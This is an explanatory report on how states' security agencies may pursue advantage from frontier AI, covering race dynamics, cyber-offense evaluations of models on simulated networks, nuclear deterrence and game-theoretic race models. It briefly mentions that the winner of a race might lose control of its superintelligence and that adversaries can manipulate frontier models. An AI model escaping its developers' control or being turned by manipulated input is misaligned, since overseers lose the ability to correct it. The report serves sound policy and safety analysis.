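# National security agencies and the pursuit of unilateral advantage from advanced AI

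## How security agencies may react to news of an AI capability

Defence ministries, armed services and intelligence agencies follow artificial intelligence (AI) because a new capability may threaten the country they protect, and because it may help them do their own work. These bodies are security actors, a term for any part of a state whose job is defence, intelligence or internal security. They are most interested in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of these models, so security actors usually learn of a new capability from outside. The evidence that reaches them, called capability information, may be a published test, a private briefing, a demonstration, a leak, or a sudden stop in researchers' publications.

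Officials can read the same information about an AI capability in opposite ways. Suppose a company finds that its model can break into well-defended computer networks. One official will want the model locked away and the country's own networks repaired. Another will want to use the model against rivals' networks. Sometimes both officials work for the same agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, defends government networks and also penetrates foreign ones. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses press reports that by June 2026 the NSA was using a model called Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The AI company Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. The research service of the US Congress found the same two views of AI in an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026.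 Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

### What militaries already use AI for

Much military AI is used for office work. The US armed forces use AI in logistics, maintenance, planning and personnel management as well as in intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The best-known military system is Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps staff find and process targets. It grew out of a 2017 project to spare analysts from watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The system has since spread well beyond targeting,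 and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced six to ten older data systems.

In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) also said that over 1.2 million people were using GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial frontier models. Stanley was also arguing for more investment. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, was less enthusiastic in November. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Damchik thought automated target recognition had proved useful but said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today".

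### The prediction in five links

Many writers on AI policy expect security actors to see the opportunity in a dangerous capability and to act on it. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important* gives one version. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It argues that governments care so much about national security that they will probably take control of AGI once they take its potential seriously, and that this could slow the spread of dangerous systems while making the contest between states more hostile. The prediction has five links:

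1. Capability information reaches a security actor, and its officials believe it.
2. The officials conclude that the capability could put their state ahead of its rivals.
3. The security actor seeks control of the technology, develops its own, or tries to speed up progress.
4. Rival states notice and respond in kind.
5. Safety suffers, because developers or armed forces test less and accept more risk than they otherwise would.

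Each link can hold while the next one fails, so the whole chain is less likely than any part of it. If, for illustration, each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the full sequence would occur about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Strong evidence for one link, such as a minister's speech about the need to win, therefore does not establish the prediction.

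Such speeches are easy to find. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, as Good Morning America reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). His statement is good evidence that a senior official thinks a lead is possible, but it is weaker evidence of what his department will do and no evidence that particular news of an AI capability changed his mind.

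A state may also decline to pursue an advantage for sound strategic reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a case in *Information Hazards* (2011). A country with a large military lead could invest heavily to widen it, but its secrets may leak faster as the gap grows. The investment would then leave the gap unchanged, and both sides would have more destructive weapons sooner. On this reasoning, the leading country should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate margin.

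A rival that later builds something similar might have built it anyway. It was reacting to the other state only if it acted because of what that state did, or what it believed, rightly or wrongly, that state was doing. Timing, internal documents and stated reasons help show whether this was the case. The Cairo Review suggests that when American companies argue both that advanced AI is dangerous and that the United States must stay ahead of China, Beijing has grounds to see those companies as part of a US national security project, and talk of safety as a way of shutting China out.

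The link between competition and weaker safety needs the same kind of comparison, because armed forces cut corners even without a rival. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, gives an example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. A poorly tested military AI system is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a race. An official who accepts a risk and gives competition as the reason is stronger evidence, and Hegseth has come close to this. In an order quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment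 is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend.

### Control, in-house development and faster progress

The middle link allows for three different responses, and they have different consequences for companies and for rivals.

Control is state power over who may build, see, use or release a model that somebody else made. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company ended up suspending access for every customer, as the British defence institute RUSI recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Milder forms of control range from compulsory reporting to government approval of particular releases, and a state can exert considerable control without owning anything.

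In-house development means building or training models inside government or in facilities it owns and directs. In the extreme case, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses, the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

Faster progress is the most loosely defined of the three. It covers anything a state does to reach or field a capability sooner than it otherwise would, such as spending money, placing contracts, relaxing rules or ordering its forces to adopt a system. Companies keep control of their models and continue to make their own decisions.

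A policy may not fit neatly into one category, as when a military buys a commercial model. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Such a purchase counts as faster progress because the military gets a capability sooner, but the seller still decides who else may have the model and sets conditions on its use. It becomes control if the state then uses threats to remove those conditions.

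First access before release is harder to classify. Under the executive order of June 2026, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the scheme is voluntary, on paper it gives the state access to the model but no control over who else sees it. Yet RUSI points out that the June directive to Anthropic came only ten days after the order, and that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Whether the government has control in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Even a wholly voluntary scheme gives the government up to a month in which it knows things about a model that its rivals do not.

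The same order calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations and to set the threshold at which the scheme applies. The NSA administers these benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Classifying a test result restricts information about a model but leaves the developer free to sell it. Secrecy becomes a means of control if the government uses a secret score to decide whether a company may release its product, because the company then has no way to contest the finding. The European Union also claims a right to evaluate models, but under a published law.

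Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon should "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation, but the same statement sets out plans for national computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, where the government could train the largest models on classified data. Training new models there would be in-house development even if company engineers did most of the work, because the government would own and direct the site. Smaller regional centres would mainly fine-tune existing models, giving them further training on specialised material such as local dialects. This is also training inside government, but it is weak evidence that the government wants to replace the companies.

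### The attention hazard and the security dilemma

Two older ideas explain why the chain might run even when nobody wants a race.

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and an attention hazard as the risk that comes from merely drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and a warning shortens the search for an effective one. In his example, if a country's public discussion of biological defence concentrates on viruses, an adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. Secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom was writing about enemies, but a state's own agencies can react in the same way. A company that briefs a defence ministry on how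 its model might disable a power grid also draws the ministry's attention to a possible weapon.

Bostrom also notes that merely demonstrating a capability can help imitators, because it proves that the capability is possible. Arbel and Tokson see an example in OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1, the company's first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but competitors learned that the approach worked and redirected their efforts. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Given the short gap, DeepSeek may have started before o1's release, and the example involves companies rather than militaries. Still, it is plausible that news of the capability redirected a rival without any leak of the design.

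John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no higher authority to protect them gather power to be safe from one another, which makes the others less secure, so they gather power in turn. Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. AI that finds flaws in software creates this problem to an unusual degree, because a state that can search its own systems for flaws can generally search a rival's, and the rival cannot easily tell which it is doing.

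Jervis also found a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

Scholars disagree about how strongly the security dilemma pushes states to compete. Jervis argues that this varies with a state's vulnerability, because only states that can survive being cheated have time to wait and see, and so can risk trusting others. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always subject to the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If Rosato is right, rivals will respond almost automatically. On Jervis's account, their response depends on how much they believe they would lose by falling behind,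 which for AI depends on how large the lead could be.

### Leads, races and ordinary modernisation

Claims about that lead often confuse a unilateral advantage with a decisive strategic advantage. A unilateral advantage is any military or intelligence gain that one state has and its rivals lack, such as a few months of knowing about software flaws that nobody else has found. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The prediction assumes only that agencies seek small and temporary gains, which intelligence agencies do routinely. Officials can want a better tool for reading foreign messages without believing that AI will change the world. But belief in a decisive advantage would make each step in the prediction more likely, because a state that expects to lose everything by coming second has little reason to wait.

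Buying new technology does not always amount to an arms race. Scharre applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal growth in military spending by two or more comparable states at once, caused by their rivalry. Military spending normally grows about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. US defence spending on AI research was roughly $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at about 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" instead, in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology best.

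The budget test is weaker for frontier models because private investors pay for most of their development. By Stanley's figures, private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion in 2025. Scharre replies that most of this money does not go into weapons. That is a fair point about arms races, but there could still be a technology race, a contest to be first in which competitors can move faster by spending less on safety. Defence budgets could stay flat throughout such a race. The signs of one are that people rush because of a rival's progress and skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. A military that adopts AI at its own pace and tests it to its usual standard is better described as modernising, even if it has a rival in mind.

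### Kinds of evidence

Strategic analysis can estimate how large a lead AI could give and how long it might last. These estimates help in judging whether officials would be right to see an opportunity, though people also act on mistaken estimates. Researchers use mathematical models of races to work out when competitors would rationally give up safety for speed. These models can reveal effects that intuition misses, but the accuracy of their results depends on their assumptions about what the competitors want and know.

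In experiments and war games, researchers can change a single piece of information and see whether participants' decisions change, which historians cannot do. However, the stakes are imaginary, and the participants are often not the officials who would decide. Historical cases such as the atomic bomb involved real stakes, and the archives open decades later, so these cases are the best source for tracing events from the first warning to the rival's response. But there are few of them, and the famous ones tend to be those in which a state did pursue the weapon.

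The only direct evidence of how governments react to frontier models is what they did in 2025 and 2026. Their conduct can show which responses they chose and how quickly, but their motives are harder to establish. Most of the documents that would reveal those motives are still secret, and a government that restricts a model may be guarding against its misuse, keeping it from rivals, or both.

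## How large a military lead advanced AI could give

How hard rivals compete over AI depends partly on how large a military lead it could give. No state has yet gained a decisive lead from AI, so strategists have to judge how large a lead is possible from the way the technology works, earlier weapons and tests of current models, and they disagree widely.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the most ambitious claim, which is that the first project to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom argued that the outcome would depend largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months could finish before any rival had started the transition. If it took decades, several projects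 would probably go through it at the same time.

In his essays *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to automate AI research within a few years. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Better sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft let the coalition destroy a very large army with few losses of its own.

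### The premises of the argument

A country can gain a decisive military lead from AI only if its developers first pull ahead of those in other countries. The gap must then last or grow. Supporters of the argument expect this because they think AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI. The country must also turn its better models into military power, and its rivals must be unable to offset that power in time.

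The first premise is easy to accept because somebody is always ahead, although a company's lead does not automatically belong to its government. The second is more speculative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a cycle in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more with the next generation. It points to early signs of this in the work that coding agents already do for AI developers. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who were giving informed opinions about a situation nobody has experienced. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

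If both sides speed up equally, the follower stays the same number of months behind, but each month contains more progress. At ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. If the coalition of 1991 was twenty years ahead of Iraq in the technologies that mattered, a state would need a two-year lead at the faster pace to repeat the result. That is within Aschenbrenner's range but well beyond the gaps that researchers measure today. The lead grows in months only if the leader speeds up more than the follower, perhaps by keeping its best research system to itself.

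The third premise covers outcomes of very different sizes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the smaller one "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from threatening their survival. The larger one, a "strategic monopoly", would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

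On the fourth premise, rivals could act before the new weapons exist. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to sabotage a project that seems close to success, using anything from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to physical strikes on its data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that the winner might lose control of its own superintelligence, in which case no state would hold the lead.

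### Getting past nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power deters attack by keeping forces that would survive a first strike and could then devastate the attacker, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI could remove this capability, and later discussed the question with 80,000 Hours. According to Rodriguez's summary of their view, if AI did undermine deterrence, it could make one state unrivalled in its ability to threaten and dominate others. But they think undermining deterrence would be very hard, because an attacker would need near-perfect success and would have to be confident of it beforehand.

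Destroying all of a state's mobile missile launchers requires a very high success rate against each one. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, it needs a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a new sensor might expose every launcher at once, or a new kind of decoy might save dozens. The attacker could not rehearse against the real defender to find out which would happen.

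Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are, among the developments that could erode mutual deterrence. Light and radio waves do not travel far in seawater, so submarine hunters rely heavily on sound. AI can pick a faint signal out of a noisy recording, but only if a sensor was near enough to record it. The searching state would therefore need sensors across huge areas of ocean. Its rival could jam or destroy them, build quieter submarines, or keep its submarines close to home.

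The case for AI is stronger for finding mobile missiles, because satellites and drones collect far more images than analysts can look through, and AI removes that limit. The defender can respond with tunnels, decoys and frequent movement. In 1991 coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's later survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. That experience is a reason to avoid overconfidence about finding launchers, but it does not show that they will stay hidden, because sensors have improved greatly since then.

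**Missile defence.** AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. A state would still have to build enough interceptors, which takes years and is hard to hide, and its rival could add missiles in the meantime. But a shield is more useful after a first strike, when fewer missiles are left to stop. If an attack destroyed 95 of a rival's 100 launchers and each survivor fired one missile, a shield that stopped 90 percent of them would let through half a missile on average. The possibility of combining an imperfect attack with an imperfect shield is the best reason to take seriously the view in Pimpale (2026), *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. Even so, an average of half a missile leaves a substantial chance of losing a city.

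**Cyber operations.** Hendrycks and colleagues consider a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, but they class it as subnuclear because the victim's missiles would survive. An attacker could instead try to block the victim's launch orders, but states have prepared for losing contact with the capital. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" that Rendall and colleagues describe as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The attacker would have to defeat these arrangements too. A state that fears losing its communications may also automate more of its launch decisions, which would risk a mistaken launch.

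**Command decisions.** An armed force that combines reports and chooses targets faster than its enemy has an advantage in battle, and the staff savings from Maven suggest that part of this advantage is already available. Faster decisions do not help it find submarines, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that adversaries can manipulate frontier models, and that systems that rely on patterns may miss the kind of context that helped people avoid disaster in past crises. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "fog of war machine", which would use AI to produce elaborate deceptions. A weaker state could use one to confuse a stronger state's AI.

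**Faster weapons research** is the hardest route to assess because it covers weapons that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, and they expect some of the results to be unforeseeable. In a 2025 publication for the research organisation RAND, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" as one of five national security problems that AGI might create. In a RAND collection published the same year, the political scientist James Fearon argued, according to a summary by Rendall and colleagues, that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Fearon's case is strong for known weapons, since defence is usually cheaper. It is weaker for an unknown weapon, because nobody can say what the countermeasure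 would be or how long it would take to build.

Despite the threat of nuclear retaliation, a lead in AI could therefore bring large gains against states without nuclear weapons, and could aid espionage and coercion among those that have them. Nuclear powers' reliance on that threat also gives them a reason to watch AI closely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that fears a disarming strike could be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded.

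### Measured ability in cyber operations

Researchers have published far more measurements for cyber operations than for any other route to a military lead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets AI models attack them without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected organisations, became the first model to finish it. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The network was weakly defended, and its designers had built in a way through.

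AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design, so a security agency helped produce this evidence of AI capability. The designers planted no attack route and followed many of the usual recommendations for defence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed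 hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter less here than they would in an estimate of crime, because an intelligence agency might get a version without them. The lack of defenders matters more, because a spy usually has to stay hidden for months and the models did not have to hide from anybody.

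Models were less successful when the security company Irregular had them look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved a challenge at the highest level, Elite. This is a big improvement between two models from one company, but GPT-6 Astra is still far from being able to break into any system it is given.

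A model may be better at exploiting flaws than its predecessors without being much better at finding them. The research group Epoch AI examined this distinction in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw). On these benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend is an average of past progress, so a seven-month lead over it does not mean that every rival needed seven months to catch up.

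The evidence was less clear for the discovery of new flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An intelligence agency would want to use such a model to build a stock of secret flaws. If spending explains much of the increase, a rival with a slightly worse model and more money could build a similar stock. Each flaw also loses most of its value once the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair.

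### How quickly rivals catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough upper limit on how long a published capability stays exclusive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks and on the institute's cyber ranges. The best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this result did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large recent advances.

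Later results suggest that the size of the lead depends on the task. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release for download. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. But on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it was never able to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October the best open model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap in general capabilities may be shorter. In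 December Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the newest Kimi model 93 days behind the best closed models.

Rivals catch up partly by copying ideas, as DeepSeek may have done after OpenAI released o1. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. Distillation could have this effect because the public versions of American models refuse to write exploits, which leaves few examples to learn from. If a government keeps a model secret, rivals cannot distill from it.

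A lead could still be lost to theft. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are files that a spy can copy. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack them, and Aschenbrenner himself warned that poor security at AI companies could hand the American lead to China. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Supporters of the decisive-lead argument can reply that a stolen model soon becomes outdated if progress is fast, and that the thief needs enough chips to run it, which US export rules try to deny to China. Both replies have some merit, but they depend on the leader protecting its next model from theft better than it protected the last.

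A lead in models can also disappear if a rival improves the tools around its own model, which may be easier than improving the model itself. When the consulting firm Booz Allen had models attack a test network, Mythos scored 80 and the next best model 49, and only Mythos broke in without a stolen password. Adding an inexpensive piece of software then erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

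### From a better model to a stronger military

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that inventing a general-purpose technology first matters as much as strategists assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that such technologies shift power between states mainly by spreading through a whole economy, and that the countries that gain most are those with enough trained people to use them. He and Allan Dafoe made a related argument about armed forces, using electricity as the main example. Electricity had broad military effects, but they took decades to arrive, as forces changed their equipment and organisation. An army may need more than six months just to sign a contract, so on this view a six-month lead in AI models is very little.

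The objection is strong for missile defences and submarine sensors, which have to be manufactured and installed. It is much weaker for hacking, because a spy agency that already has skilled hackers and access to foreign networks can use better software almost at once. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos on Chinese networks by June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model. Adoption elsewhere could also speed up if AI eventually takes over much of the planning, engineering and factory work, but that assumes the kind of transformation that the argument for a decisive lead is meant to prove.

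Real cyberattacks have so far changed less than the test scores. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and relied largely on cheap open models, illegally resold access and hacking tools already in circulation. Such attacks are faster and cheaper than before, and they use capabilities that many groups share. A careful state operation with a secret model would leave fewer public traces, so the NCSC's findings reveal little about what the leading intelligence agencies can do.

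### What strategic analysis can establish

An argument of this kind can identify what a decisive lead would require, and sometimes show that a proposed route to one is incomplete. Better analysis of sonar data, for example, cannot make up for missing sensors. Such an argument can also identify what evidence should change people's minds. The case for a lasting lead would be stronger if the gap between leaders and followers grew over several generations of models, or if a government kept a clearly superior system secret for years. In 2026, AISI and Epoch AI measured cyber gaps of four to seven months, which support the much smaller claim that a state with early access to the best model can gain a temporary advantage in espionage and sabotage.

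No such measurement can give a probability for a weapon nobody has designed. Estimates for such a weapon rest on judgements about how far intelligence can substitute for experiments, factories and time, and well-informed people differ on this by orders of magnitude. Governments will differ too. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so two rivals could study the same test results and each conclude that it was winning, or that it was about to lose.

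## Mathematical models of technology races

Economists and political scientists use simple mathematical models to work out how beliefs like these affect a race. In most of these models, two or more competitors each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest model, the prisoner's dilemma, two states each choose to race or hold back. Racing is better for each state regardless of what the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. News about a rival's progress does not change this choice, because racing is best whether the rival is level, ahead or far behind. To study how states react to information about capabilities, a modeller has to let them choose how careful to be.

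### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

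Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and one can win by being slightly less cautious. If μ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than differences in caution.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the model can be higher when the teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any capabilities, even its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. With μ = 4, the three figures are 0, 8 and 23 percent.

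When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones skimp on precautions. They win only if their rival is also weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut their precautions if they are nearly level, and near-ties are more common than pairs of weak teams. Armstrong and colleagues called this increase in risk "the curse of too much information". They found that the effect can reverse when enmity is low. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, for example, their formulas give a risk of 78 percent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 percent when they know both.

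In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck, and in a later model the curse depends on how much luck there is.

### A model with luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the same idea to two states competing for a dangerous military technology. Their model has these parts:

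- State i has a capability x_i, which it cannot change during the race.
- It chooses a safety level s_i between 0 and 1.
- Its performance is k_i = x_i − s_i, so each unit of safety costs a unit of performance.
- Its chance of winning is P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)), where m is the decisiveness of the race.
- Its expected payoff is s_i·P(i wins) + (1 − η)·s_j·P(j wins), where η is enmity.

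Decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their performance. As m approaches infinity, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 1, and the model reduces to the earlier one. Enmity is how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. Only the winner uses the technology, so the chance of disaster depends on the winner's safety level.

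The mathematics is simplest at η = 1, where the second half of the payoff disappears and state i maximizes s_i·P(i wins). A little more safety makes victory more valuable but less likely. These effects balance when s_i = 1/(m × P(j wins)), or if that formula gives more than 1, the state chooses s_i = 1. A state therefore chooses more safety when its rival is less likely to win.

Suppose m = 4 and the two states are equally capable. Each wins half the time, so each chooses s = 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

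Suppose that one state is well ahead and wins 75 percent of the time. The leader chooses a safety level of 1/(4 × 0.25) = 1, which is complete safety, and the laggard chooses 1/(4 × 0.75) = 1/3. To win that often, the leader's performance must exceed the laggard's by ln(3)/4, or about 0.27. The leader also gives up 0.67 more performance for safety than the laggard does, so its capability must be about 0.94 higher. A disaster happens only if the laggard wins and then fails, which has a probability of 0.25 × 2/3, or about 17 percent.

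The same calculation for other values of m, still with η = 1, gives these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, equal states | Disaster risk, capability gap of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 23% |

At m = 10, equal states choose a safety level of only 0.2, because each knows that a small cut in safety could win the race and that its rival knows this too. At m = 2, cutting safety helps so little that equal states take no risk. A gap between the states then makes the race slightly more dangerous, because the one behind starts taking risks.

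Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. If m = 4 and both capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, each state chooses a safety level of about 0.75, and the risk is about 25 percent. Learning that their capabilities are equal doubles the risk to 50 percent, while learning of a gap of 0.94 reduces it to 17 percent. In this example, learning the gap lowers the risk only if the gap exceeds about 0.81, as it does for only about 4 percent of pairs.

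### Secret and public capabilities

Real states usually know something about their own capabilities and less about their rivals'. When capabilities are private in this way, a weak state thinks it is probably behind and takes risks to catch up, while a strong state thinks it is probably ahead and can be careful. If both capabilities then become public, the states learn that they have little reason to compete if their capabilities are far apart, and a great deal if they are close.

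Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisiveness determines which of these effects is larger. In their simulation, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when decisiveness, m, was above 6, and safer when it was below. As m falls, states that know they are level see less to gain from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly. The weak ones keep cutting corners, and they win more often because luck matters more.

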